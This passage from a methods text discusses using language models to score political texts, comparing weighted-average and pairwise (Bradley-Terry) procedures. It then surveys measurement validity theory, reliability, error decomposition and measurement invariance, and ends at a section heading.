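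Models tend to bunch their scores on a few numbers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the ads in one set of campaign ads either a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. This may come partly from their training text. In one large training collection, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about one million times. Bunching gives the same score to texts that differ, and it leaves gaps between scores that may not exist between the texts.

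Scores from different models also cluster at different values. When Licht and colleagues had several models score the same texts, the scores agreed moderately at best, even among models from the same family. A researcher who reported the share of ads scoring 8 or more could get quite different results by switching models.

### Averaging over the model's probabilities

The most probable answer leaves out much of what the model calculated. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to the answer 8, 0.2 to 7 and 0.1 to 5. The recorded score would be 8, but the researcher can use all three probabilities by taking a weighted average:

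*s* = Σ P(*k*) × *k* / Σ P(*k*)

Here *k* stands for each point on the scale, P(*k*) is the probability of that answer, and Σ means "add up over all the points". In the example, 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.5. The division changes nothing here because the probabilities add up to 1, but it matters when the model gives some probability to tokens that aren't on the scale, such as the first word of a sentence. If those tokens had a fifth of the probability, the other three probabilities would shrink to 0.56, 0.16 and 0.08. The sum would be 6.0, and dividing by 0.8 would again give 7.5.

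The average separates texts that would otherwise tie. If the model assigns another ad a probability of 0.7 for a score of 8, 0.2 for 9 and 0.1 for 7, the most likely score is also 8, but the average is 8.1. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) applied the method outside politics, to essays by language learners that GPT-4.1 and two open models graded from 0 to 9.

Weighting the answers by their probabilities helps little when the model puts nearly all the probability on one answer. With 0.98 on 8 and 0.02 on 7, the average is 7.98, and the scores stay bunched. Llama 3.3 70B put so much probability on single answers that weighting barely changed its scores. The researcher also needs access to the probabilities, which companies often restrict. When Licht and colleagues tried the method with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the company's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most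 likely tokens. Typically, more than 90 percent of texts had at least one of the nine answers missing from that list.

The weighted average is also a combining rule, and it has the same weakness as an average of democracy components. If an ad could be read as either sincere praise or heavy sarcasm, a model could give the answers 1 and 9 a probability of 0.5 each. The average would be 5, the score for a moderately negative ad, even though the ad isn't moderate on either reading.

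### Comparing texts in pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two ads is more negative than to rate either from 1 to 9. A researcher can also give a language model many pairs of texts, ask which text in each pair has more of the quality being measured, and calculate a score for each text from the answers.

The order of the texts can affect the model's answer, so Licht and colleagues presented every pair in four ways, swapping the positions of the texts and the labels "Text 1" and "Text 2". In one example, the model's probability of choosing a particular text was 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651 across the four versions. They used the average, 0.688. If they had asked only once, the model might have picked either text, depending on the arrangement.

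The usual way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each text *i* has a position *z*ᵢ on a single scale, and that the chance of one text beating another depends only on the gap between them:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)))

If two texts have the same position, each has an even chance of being chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the higher text a 0.73 chance and a gap of 2 gives it 0.88. The researcher doesn't know the positions, so a program searches for the ones that make the observed choices most probable.

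Suppose people choose ad I over ad J 73 times in 100, and ad J over ad K equally often. Each estimated gap is about 1, so ad I should be about 2 above ad K and beat it 88 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. If people do compare them and ad K often wins, no set of positions will fit all three results well. That could happen if judges cared about personal insults in one comparison and about attacks on a candidate's record in another. The formula assumes that the concept has a single dimension, so it may fit poorly if the researcher has defined the concept as having several.

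The researcher doesn't need every comparison, because the model can estimate the missing ones. Licht and colleagues used 9,489 of the 436,645 possible pairs among 935 ads. Counting wins is riskier with so few pairs, because an ad that happened to be compared only with gentle ones would look harsh. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which win counts and Bradley-Terry scores performed almost identically when every pair was available, but Bradley-Terry did slightly better when some were missing. Judges may also declare a tie, which the basic formula doesn't allow. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), which ranked 1,271 debate arguments from 13,952 comparisons, counted each tie as one win for each argument.

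Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 4 to every score leaves the differences between them, and so all the predictions, unchanged. The scores can show that one ad is more negative than another, but not that half of all ads are negative. Even if every ad in a collection were mild, one of them would still have the highest score.

### Training a model on pairs

A researcher who already has human comparisons can use them to fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on her own examples. The model reads one text at a time and produces a number *r*. For each pair in which people chose one text over the other, the program calculates a penalty:

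penalty = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(*r* of the chosen text − *r* of the other))))

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice people made. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen text 1 point higher than the other text, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Afterwards, the model can score a new text without comparing it with another.

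AI companies use the same technique to train models on people's preferences between answers. Its main appeal here is that the model can be small. Licht and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, which is far smaller than the chatbots they prompted and much cheaper to run.

### A test on three kinds of political text

Licht and colleagues tested these procedures on three collections of texts that people had already compared in pairs. The first two come from Carlson and Montgomery (2017). The first contains 334 answers to an open survey question about immigration, which crowd workers compared for fear, anxiety or worry, but not for dislike or blame. The second contains transcripts of 935 ads from the 2008 US Senate elections, compared for negativity towards the candidates they mention. The third, from Park (2021), contains 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, which workers compared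 for grandstanding, meaning that a speaker airs opinions instead of seeking information.

The instructions for scoring the ads define negativity on a scale from praise to attack, and they generally rank an attack on someone's character as more negative than an attack on his record. This differs from defining negativity as criticism of an opponent, because an ad can score low by praising a candidate warmly. The coders and the models also worked without images.

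For each collection, Licht and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the human choices and used the results as reference scores. They then judged each procedure on 100 texts by two measures. The rank correlation is the ordinary correlation calculated on the texts' ranks, so it measures only how similarly two sets of scores order the texts. The root mean squared error measures the size of the errors. It is the square root of the average squared error, so it is 0 for a perfect match and large errors count more heavily than small ones.

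The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 72B and the fine-tuned DeBERTa. Qwen 2.5 72B was the largest model tested from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its prompts included five scored examples. The first number in each cell is the rank correlation, and the second is the root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Procedure | Immigration fear | Ad negativity | Grandstanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
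| Qwen, comparing pairs | 0.84; 0.16 | 0.87; 0.19 | 0.56; 0.19 |
| Qwen, weighted average | 0.87; 0.20 | 0.92; 0.17 | 0.66; 0.29 |
| DeBERTa, trained on 2,000 pairs | 0.89; 0.19 | 0.89; 0.19 | 0.73; 0.22 |
| DeBERTa, trained on all available pairs | 0.91; 0.18 | 0.91; 0.19 | 0.78; 0.16 |

Asking the models to compare texts gave better measurements than simply asking them for a number, but the weighted average ranked the texts better still. The weighted average also takes less computation, because the model reads each text only once. Licht and colleagues conclude that the advantage of comparisons for human judges did not carry over to these models.

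On immigration fear and grandstanding, Qwen's comparisons ranked the texts less well than its weighted averages did, but their scores were closer to the reference scores. This may be partly because the reference scores are also Bradley-Terry scores, so the comparison method produces scores with a similar distribution. A researcher who needs a ranking has good reason to use the weighted average, but the evidence is more mixed if she cares about distances between texts.

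On grandstanding, DeBERTa fine-tuned on only 500 pairs reached a rank correlation of 0.67, slightly above the best prompted result of 0.66. The concept was hard for every method, and none predicted more than about 69 percent of individual human choices, though people may also disagree more often about grandstanding than about attack ads.

The prompted models in this test date from 2024 and have since been replaced by newer ones. Jo and colleagues show that models from 2026 still give different scores when the scale changes, but they didn't compare the three procedures. It is therefore uncertain whether the weighted average would still perform best.

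### Right order, wrong distances

A model can rank texts almost perfectly and still give badly distorted scores. In this invented example, the model's scores cluster near the top of the scale.

| Ad | Reference score | Model score | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| I | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| J | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| K | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| L | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. The squared errors add up to about 0.507. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a root mean squared error of 0.32, nearly a third of the scale.

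Suppose one candidate ran ads H and L and her opponent ran I and J. By the reference scores, her ads average 0.5 and his average 0.4, so she ran the more negative campaign. The model's scores average 0.5 for her and 0.865 for him, which reverses the comparison even though no pair of ads is in the wrong order. Social scientists often average scores by party, year or country, so a high rank correlation is weaker support for their results than it may seem.

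Something like this happened with the Senate ads. With weighted averages and no examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91. Llama's error was still more than twice as large as Qwen's (0.29 versus 0.13) because its scores still clustered around a few values. GPT-4o's results were closer to Llama's, with a correlation of 0.89 and an error of 0.25.

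*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) later found a similar problem in a much larger set of texts. The study used GPT-4.1 to estimate the rating from 0 to 10 that each of about 10,000 baseball fans had given, based on what they had written about a day at the ballpark. The rank correlation was 0.86, but the estimates were about one point too low on average, and 1.6 points too low for fans who had given a 7 or an 8. A team that replaced its survey with the model could still tell its better days from its worse ones, but its average satisfaction score would drop by about a point even if fans were just as satisfied as before.

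Hong and colleagues, who work for a company that offers this kind of text analysis, argue that the gap isn't simply an error. A fan may rate her day a 10 and then write about the queues and the price of parking, because those are what she has to report. This is plausible, and it would mean that the text and the rating measure different things. But the study simply asked the model for a number, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this explanation from the model's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites earlier work in which scores stayed too low across prompts and models, so rewording the question may not remove the gap.

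### Compared with how well people agree

A rank correlation of 0.91 is hard to judge without knowing how closely two groups of people would agree. Carlson and Montgomery's data allow a rough comparison, because experts had also rated the texts one at a time. For the ads, the experts' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the scores from the crowd workers' comparisons. Qwen 2.5 72B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the crowd's scores and 0.90 with the experts' ratings, both higher than the correlation between the two groups.

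The result for immigration fear was less clear. Crowd and expert ratings correlated at 0.77. Qwen's scores correlated at 0.85 with the crowd's ratings but only 0.72 with the experts'.

The two groups differed in method as well as expertise, and either difference could have lowered their agreement. The models' prompts were also based on the published coding instructions, which may have helped them match the crowd. We therefore can't conclude that the model rates ads better than people do.

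Some of the remaining disagreement may come from mistakes in the human scores. Licht and colleagues selected 60 pairs of immigration answers that Qwen and the crowd's scores ranked in opposite orders, and four people judged each pair without knowing which ranking came from which source. The majority sided with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the crowd's scores on one, and neither ranking won a majority on the other 18. Two of the four judges co-wrote the study. The pairs were also extreme cases, so the result is weak evidence about typical answers. Still, it is a reason to ask whether human ratings should be the standard.

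## What makes a score valid, and how validity differs from reliability

Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* defines measurement as valid when a researcher can meaningfully interpret an indicator's scores in terms of the systematized concept behind the indicator. A match between a model's scores and a panel's ratings doesn't establish validity in this sense, because it doesn't show what either set of numbers means.

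For a measurement to be valid, the scores, the indicator and the concept all have to fit together. For example, the rule that classifies a campaign ad by which candidates it features may work well for a researcher who defines negativity as openly attacking an opponent. If a colleague uses the same scores to study all criticism, stated or implied, the measurement is no longer valid, because he will read "positive" as "contains no criticism". Scores can also be wrong when the rule suits the concept, for example if tired coders apply it carelessly. Calling an indicator "valid" is therefore shorthand that leaves out what the indicator is valid for.

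Adcock and Collier add that every interpretation of a score is a falsifiable claim. If one ad scores 8 for negativity and another scores 3, the researcher is claiming that the first is more negative in her sense of the word, and she could be wrong. She should validate the claim as she would test any hypothesis, by looking for evidence that might count against it.

Evidence of measurement validity doesn't show that a causal claim is true. A researcher could measure the negativity of every ad perfectly and still be wrong that negative ads keep people at home on election day.

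### From three validities to one

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, testers in the first half of the twentieth century thought of validity as a fixed property of a test that they could express as a statistic. They checked whether the test's scores agreed with some other measure.

In 1954 the American Psychological Association's official standards listed four types of validity. The 1966 edition merged two of them, and the resulting three became orthodoxy in psychology:

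- Content validity was the degree to which an indicator represented everything the concept included.
- Criterion validity was the degree to which scores went together with a variable that researchers accepted as a direct measure of the same thing.
- Construct validity had several meanings, but it usually concerned whether scores were related to other measures as theory predicted. (Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had described such a network of theoretical relations in 1955.)

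In 1980 the psychologist Robert Guion compared the three types of validity to a "holy trinity" offering "three different roads to psychometric salvation". He complained that testers too often thought any one type was enough.

A test can have content validity and criterion validity and still produce misleading scores. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, used the example of a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. Suppose a mathematics test sets easy problems in difficult prose. A committee might find that it has content validity, because every problem comes from the syllabus. It might also have criterion validity, because its scores predict grades in a later course, especially if that course requires a lot of reading. Yet a low score could mean that a student reads slowly, and her teacher would wrongly conclude that she is bad at mathematics.

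Psychologists gradually came to treat the three validities as three kinds of evidence about one question. They called that question "construct validity", a term that had previously named only one of the three. In 1995 Pamela Moss reported a "close to universal consensus" on this view among validity theorists.

Adcock and Collier accepted the change but called the overall question "measurement validity", because political scientists were already using "construct validity" for particular procedures. They also referred to types of validation rather than types of validity, which makes Guion's mistake harder to make. A researcher who says she "carried out content validation" is describing one check and may need others, whereas "established content validity" sounds as though she has finished.

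Adcock and Collier sorted validity checks into content validation, convergent and discriminant validation, and nomological validation. Criterion validation works when a direct measure exists, as when researchers compare people's answers about whether they voted with official records, but there is no official record of how democratic a country is. Adcock and Collier therefore treated criterion validation as a special case of convergent validation rather than a separate type, one in which the researcher has great confidence in the other indicator.

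### Should the consequences count?

Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, agreed that validity is a property of the meaning of scores, not of the test. Adcock and Collier took from his earlier work the idea that interpretations are falsifiable. But Messick's concept of validity also covered the actions people base on scores and the social consequences of those actions.

The name of a construct carries a judgement, as "negative" does for many citizens, and a researcher who ignores this overlooks part of what her scores mean to people. The consequences of using a test can also reveal its faults. If poor readers keep ending up in remedial mathematics, someone should check how much reading the test requires.

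Some measurement specialists objected that Messick's view overburdens the concept of validity. Messick replied that values had always been part of what scores mean and that his view only made them explicit.

A distinction Messick himself drew weakens this reply. He held that bad consequences count against validity only if they come from a fault in the measurement. Either the test leaves out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or the scores also reflect something foreign to it (construct-irrelevant variance). If an accurate test shows that some pupils know less mathematics and a school turns them away, that is a problem of social policy. A researcher can therefore describe a measurement fault without mentioning the consequences that helped her find it. Adcock and Collier could accept consequences as clues to such faults without changing their definition. Messick's view has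 more force on whether a school should use the test at all, which an accurate score doesn't settle.

### Validation as an argument for a use

Michael Kane's 1992 approach to validity starts from how test scores are used. As Messick describes it, a tester lays out the argument that leads from the scores to a decision, then looks for evidence where the argument most needs support. Kane's example was a placement test that assigns students to remedial algebra or to calculus, and he identified seven assumptions behind it.

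A written argument about what a score means helps a researcher decide what to check first, since she could collect evidence forever. It also explains why the same scores can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. If a democracy index puts countries in the right order but rates them all one point too high, it can support the claim that one country is more democratic than another, but not a count of the countries that score above 7.

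The tester may leave out the assumption that turns out to be false. Messick found such a gap in Kane's own example. Kane hadn't examined the use of a total score, which lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another. Suppose a student gets 10 out of 10 on equations and 2 out of 10 on functions. Her total is 12, the same as a classmate's who gets 6 on each, but her weakness in functions could cause her to fail calculus.

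Messick therefore wanted testers to check their arguments against six aspects of validity: the content of the tasks, the mental processes people use to answer them, the way the scoring combines the parts, how far the results generalise, how they relate to other measures, and what consequences they have. A tester who left one out would have to defend the omission.

### Must the attribute exist and cause the scores?

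Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid under this definition because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand.

The causal definition separates validity from the evidence for it. For Messick, validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score, so a test could become more valid when someone publishes a favourable study, without any change to the test. On the causal definition, the study only gives people more reason to believe that the test was already valid. This is closer to how most people use the word "valid", and it seems right for thermometers.

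The causal condition also rules out a model that responds to ominous wording instead of the attacks that usually come with it, a problem that correlations may not reveal. Borsboom and colleagues want validation to focus on how the attribute affects the scores. With text, a researcher can often test this directly, for example by rewriting an attack ad in cheerful language, keeping the criticism, and seeing whether the score falls.

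The existence condition causes more trouble. The psychologist McCullough (2017) defends the definition in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* and accepts its consequences. Sometimes we can be confident that a trait exists but not that it causes the readings, and sometimes it isn't clear that the trait exists, in which case no device can measure it. It is hard to know whether democracy meets the condition. Countries certainly differ in whether officials count votes honestly, but scholars choose which combination of such features to call "democracy."

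If fair elections and civil liberties make up democracy, it is also odd to say that democracy causes a country to score well on them. The causal condition still makes sense for each part, since honest vote counting should lead coders to give a high grade for clean elections.

*A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) separates the validity of a measure, which is relative to a construct, from the legitimacy of the construct itself. On this view, someone who doubts that negativity is a real attribute is questioning its legitimacy, and she can still ask whether a set of scores captures it. Adcock and Collier made a similar distinction. Adcock recalls that they wanted scholars to defend their choice of concept by the goals of their research, not by claiming that the concept is true. A researcher who shares that attitude can't accept the existence condition as it stands.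 She still has good reason to keep the causal condition wherever it applies, because a score that doesn't respond to the thing she defined is of no use to her.

### Bias and random error

On any of these definitions, a researcher needs to know what kind of errors her scores contain. Bias runs in a consistent direction, while random error changes from one measurement to the next. The mean squared error (the square of the root mean squared error) has two parts:

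mean squared error = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

The variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. The equation always holds because each error equals the mean error plus a remainder, and the remainders add up to zero. Squaring the errors and averaging them therefore leaves only the squared mean error and the variance.

Here are three invented models that each score five texts.

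| Model | Errors | Mean error | Variance | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| B | +2, −2, +1, −1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| C | +3, −1, +2, 0, +1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

Model A scores every text 1 point too high, so the differences between texts are correct and subtracting 1 from each score would fix the error. Model B's average is exactly right, but it scores four of the five texts wrong, and subtracting the same number from every score can't fix that. Model C has both problems.

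A single set of scores doesn't justify treating the mean error as the bias and the variance as the random error. Suppose the text with the −2 error is an ad that attacks by implication, and model B underrates it by 2 points every time. That error is systematic, even though it is counted in the variance. The researcher has to score the texts again to find out which errors persist. The calculation also requires true scores, which nobody has for a construct, so she has to use reference ratings that also contain errors.

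Persistent errors do the most damage when they correlate with something the researcher wants to study. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) emphasise this in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, drawing on a formal analysis by Ludwig and colleagues. Even a highly accurate model can have this problem. In an invented example, two parties each run 500 ads, and 200 of each party's ads are attacks. A model labels 95 percent of the 1,000 ads correctly, but all 50 of its mistakes are non-attack ads by one party that it labels as attacks. That party now appears to have run 250 attack ads, or 50 percent, against 40 percent for its rival, a ten-point difference produced entirely by the model's errors.

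### Can unreliable scores be valid?

Reliability is the consistency of scores when someone repeats the measurement, so random error lowers it. Methodologists disagree about whether random error also lowers validity. Some hold that validity concerns only bias, so scores that scatter widely can still be valid if they are right on average. Others don't consider scores valid if they contain a lot of random error, so they treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

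Adcock and Collier describe both positions in *Measurement Validity* and decline to choose between them. They focus on the systematic error that arises when researchers connect concepts, indicators and scores badly, so they mostly use "validity" in the sense that concerns bias.

How much random error matters depends on how a researcher uses the scores. Model B's errors have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1.4. If errors of that size are independent and average out to zero, the mean score of 1,000 ads will typically be off by only 1.4 / √1000, or about 0.04, so a claim about the average ad is safe. But a researcher who wants to know whether one particular country deserves a 5 or a 3 needs each score to be close to the true value. For her purpose, an unreliable measure can be as unhelpful as an invalid one, even if it is right on average.

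Both camps agree that reliable scores can be invalid. A program that gives every ad a 5 is perfectly consistent.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Random error also pulls correlations towards zero. This matters when a researcher compares a model with human reference ratings, because raters misread texts and get tired. A model that matched their settled opinions perfectly would still not correlate at 1 with the ratings they actually gave. The usual correction, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, is:

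corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

Reliability here is the share of variance in the ratings that isn't random error. One way to estimate it is to have two equally good panels rate the same texts independently and correlate their ratings. If a model's scores correlate at 0.60 with ratings whose reliability is 0.81, the correlation corrected for random error in the ratings is 0.60 / √0.81, or 0.67.

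The square root appears because correlation depends on standard deviations. If 81 percent of the variance is stable, the stable part has a standard deviation 0.9 times that of the ratings. The noise increases the spread of the ratings but is unrelated to the model's scores, so the correlation shrinks to nine tenths of what it would be without the noise.

The 0.67 is an estimate of how well the model would agree with these raters if they made no random errors, not of how well it measures the construct. If all the raters mistake ominous wording for criticism, that shared mistake is part of the stable variance, and the correction does not remove it. The formula also assumes that the raters' random errors are uncorrelated with the model's. If the researcher underestimates the reliability, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, the maximum possible value. For example, an observed correlation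 of 0.75 with a reliability of 0.50 gives 1.06. It is sensible to report the uncorrected correlation as well.

### Asking the model again

A researcher can check a model's consistency by running it again. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one, so the same prompt and text can produce a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. The researcher can average several runs, or remove most of the variation by always picking the most probable token. Agreement between runs is therefore rather weak evidence of validity, since she can increase it by changing a setting without improving the measure.

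Camuffo and colleagues distinguish agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model from agreement between different prompts and between different models. In tasks typical of research on business strategy, they found that seemingly minor choices, such as the model or the phrasing of the prompt, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points, which a researcher would not see by only repeating the same prompt.

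They recommend using several prompts, several runs and several models, with stated rules for combining the answers. This makes it harder for researchers to keep adjusting a prompt until they get the result they want. They liken this to having several people code the same texts. The comparison suits different models better than repeated runs, which are more like asking one coder the same question twice. Even different models may make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar text.

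Camuffo and colleagues also advise against using language models for constructs on which expert disagreement is meaningful and not just noise. Taken strictly, this advice would rule out democracy and many other concepts in political science. If experts disagree about the definition, a researcher can choose one and ask the model to apply it. The advice is more persuasive where experts share a definition but still disagree about how it applies to particular cases.

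### Almost perfect agreement with itself

Between February 2020 and April 2021, companies, public authorities, campaign groups, citizens and others submitted 857 texts to a European Commission public consultation on regulating AI. In 348 cases, the sender had also answered survey questions on the same subjects, so the text could be compared with the sender's survey answers.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B score each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and emphasis on explainability (whether people can understand how an AI system reaches its decisions). They ran the scoring five times and measured agreement between runs with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between texts rather than between runs.

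| Subject | Agreement between runs | Correlation with survey answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 0.995 | 0.03 |
| Rights | 0.996 | 0.18 |
| Explainability | 0.994 | 0.10 |

The model's scores were almost perfectly consistent but nearly useless for predicting the survey answers. For individual stakeholders, the model's score and the survey answer could differ by up to about 4 points in either direction on a 5-point scale.

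Careless survey answers are unlikely to fully explain the low correlations. Even if half the variance in the answers were random error, as in a poor survey, correcting for unreliability would raise the highest correlation only from 0.18 to 0.25 and the lowest from 0.03 to 0.04.

The wording explains some of the gap. The prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was about them. The model was also instructed to give a 0 for any subject that a text didn't mention. A hospital that is very worried about accidents but uses its submission to complain about liability law would therefore get a 0 for safety. A trade association that discussed safety rules at length because it hoped to weaken them could get a 4.

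Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then wrote a new prompt, with a more detailed scale and worked examples, that told the model to predict the survey answers. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.16, which is hardly an improvement. They didn't keep adjusting the prompt to fit the survey, because a good match would then have mainly reflected those adjustments. A better prompt may therefore exist, but the texts may also lack the information needed to predict the answers.

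### Do the texts and the survey capture different things?

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina argue that the low correlations do not necessarily make the text scores worthless, because public submissions and survey answers capture different things. An organisation writes its submission for regulators, competitors and customers, and may stress a risk for reasons other than worry.

They support this by comparing types of organisation. After putting both measures on a common scale, they subtracted each stakeholder's survey score from its text score. The 38 business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in the survey, by 1.00 on average, while the 15 public authorities expressed less, by 0.70. Random noise alone shouldn't produce a gap that depends on the type of organisation. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't claim that the gap shows exaggeration, because differences in expertise,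 or in how organisations usually write such documents, could produce the same pattern.

The survey can be inaccurate too, because respondents may give the answer that looks best. If most of them choose the top of the scale, the survey scores also have little variation for any other measure to correlate with.

But the reply changes the claim the researcher has to defend from "these scores show how concerned stakeholders are" to "these scores show how strongly submissions emphasise a concern". In Adcock and Collier's terms, she has adopted a different systematized concept, and she can't use the survey to check whether the scores capture it. She would need other evidence, such as ratings of emphasis from people who had read the same submissions.

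The differences between organisations don't fill that gap. Business associations might just write longer submissions that mention more subjects, and a model that gave higher scores for mentions would then rate them higher. The scores may also not separate the subjects well, though the correlations are too low to be more than weak evidence of this. The model's rights score correlated almost as highly with the survey answers on explainability (0.16) as with those on rights (0.18), so it may reflect a general tendency to raise concerns about AI.

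The new interpretation could still be correct, and it might be useful in a study of public lobbying. For someone who wants to know which organisations are actually worried about AI, the survey is a better starting point, despite its faults, than five nearly identical readings of what those organisations chose to publish.

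## Measures that are valid in one setting and not in another

A measure that has been carefully checked in one country may not be valid in another, because the same score can mean different things in different countries, periods, social groups or media. For example, some people tend to choose the ends of a survey scale, while others stay near the middle. Bachman and O'Malley showed in 1984 that this tendency varied with race, and argued that apparently important differences between racial groups might partly reflect different ways of answering questions.

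*Measurement Validity* therefore limits every claim of validity, at least at first, to the cases that someone has examined. A researcher who has shown that her scores capture negativity in American Senate ads may find that they also capture it in British party broadcasts, but she needs separate evidence for that.

Taken to an extreme, this caution would rule out comparison. The international relations scholar Markus Fischer warned that the "claim to context dependency" could "make impossible the collective pursuit of empirical knowledge". Adcock and Collier looked for a middle course, in which researchers adapt their measurement to each setting so that scores mean the same thing across settings, a property they call equivalence.

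### Adapting the measure to the place

One way to keep a measure valid across settings is to look for the same thing in different places, which Adcock and Collier call using context-specific domains of observation. Scholars had described the United States as a "welfare laggard" because it had no large European-style programmes until the New Deal of the 1930s. Theda Skocpol replied that they had looked at the wrong area of policy. The country had earlier provided benefits for veterans and support for mothers and children, which a search for European-style programmes would miss.

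A researcher can also change the scoring procedure by using context-specific indicators. In 1969 Nie, Powell and Prewitt compared political participation in five countries, and one of their indicators was membership of a political party. It meant roughly the same thing in four of the countries, but American parties had a different kind of membership, so for the United States they included taking part in election campaigns in the overall index instead.

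The remaining method, an adjusted common indicator, uses the same indicator for every country but corrects the scores. Moene and Wallerstein (2000) measured how much rich countries spent on people outside the labour force, and they included public spending on health care in the measure. They argued that this spending went largely to people outside the labour force in the United States, but to everyone regardless of employment in other countries. They therefore multiplied the other countries' health care figures by a number below 1.

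Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States spends 6 percent of its national income on public health care, nearly all of it on people outside the labour force, and another country spends 8 percent on everyone. If half of the second country's spending goes to people outside the labour force, its adjusted figure is 4 percent and the United States ranks higher. If the share is 80 percent, the adjusted figure is 6.4 percent and the second country ranks higher. The ranking depends on the share the researcher chooses, so she has to justify that choice with evidence about who receives the money.

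The other two methods need the same kind of defence. A critic of Skocpol could say that veterans' pensions reward service, whereas a welfare state supports people because they are citizens. Whether the pensions count as part of a welfare state depends on the systematized concept. Many of them count if it is "public money for people who need it", but not if it is "support that every citizen can claim". If researchers don't fix the definition in advance, they could keep finding local equivalents until every country counted as having a welfare state.

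### Using the same measure everywhere

Sometimes a researcher should make none of these adjustments. By the late twentieth century, scholars considered universal suffrage and civil rights for the whole population essential to full democracy, but in the nineteenth century they did not. Applying the later standard to the earlier period excludes European countries that historians have long treated as classic cases of early democratisation. Some scholars therefore score each regime by the norms of its own time.

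That is reasonable for a study of how regimes came to meet the standards of their time, but it would be a poor choice for a study of women's exclusion from politics, because a regime that barred all women from voting could receive the highest score. A study of exclusion has to apply the same standard to 1880 and 1980.

Many scholars of late twentieth-century democratisation deliberately used a minimal definition of democracy and applied it identically to every country. They thought formal procedures such as elections were important even where their local meanings differed. Guillermo O'Donnell, who paid great attention to the context of democracy, also insisted on keeping a minimal definition based on procedures. Applying the same measure everywhere also helps researchers who want to learn whether elections have different effects in different countries, because adjusting election scores for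 local significance would build part of the answer into the measure.

### When a constant spoils the average

Statisticians study equivalence under the name of measurement invariance. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, a conference presentation, uses the standard equation, which says that a person's answer to a question has three parts:

answer = τ + λ × true level + error

The intercept τ is the expected answer from someone whose true level is zero. The loading λ is how much the expected answer rises when the true level rises by one point.

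Suppose two groups are equally angry at politicians, with a true average of 4, and λ is 1 in both. In the first group τ is 0, so the average answer is 4. People in the second group express themselves more strongly, so τ is 1 and the average answer is 5. A researcher who compared the averages would report a difference in anger that doesn't exist. Adding a constant to every answer in a group doesn't change the correlations within it, so she could still test whether angrier people vote more in each group.

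Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, sets out what each degree of invariance permits.

| Level | What has to be the same in every group | What a researcher can compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | The way questions group together into constructs | No numbers yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How much people vary, and how the construct varies with others |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Averages |

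Surveys often fail at the last level. Koc and Pokropek (2022) found that the European Social Survey's questions on political participation did not meet the classical requirements for comparing levels of participation across countries or years. Some methodologists argue that tests of exact equality are too strict, because a survey can fail them even when the differences are negligible. They have developed tests that allow for small differences.

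A measure can also pass the test when one group's answers are all too high by the same amount, because the test looks for questions on which the difference between groups is larger or smaller than on the others. Suppose a survey has three questions, all with loadings of 1, and the first group averages 4 on each. If the second group averages 5, 4 and 4, the first question looks suspicious. But if the second group has the same true average as the first and its members add a point to every answer, it averages 5 on each question, just as a group with a true average of 5 would. No analysis of these answers alone can separate the two explanations, so the researcher needs outside information, such as how members of both groups rate something identical.

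### Experts with different standards

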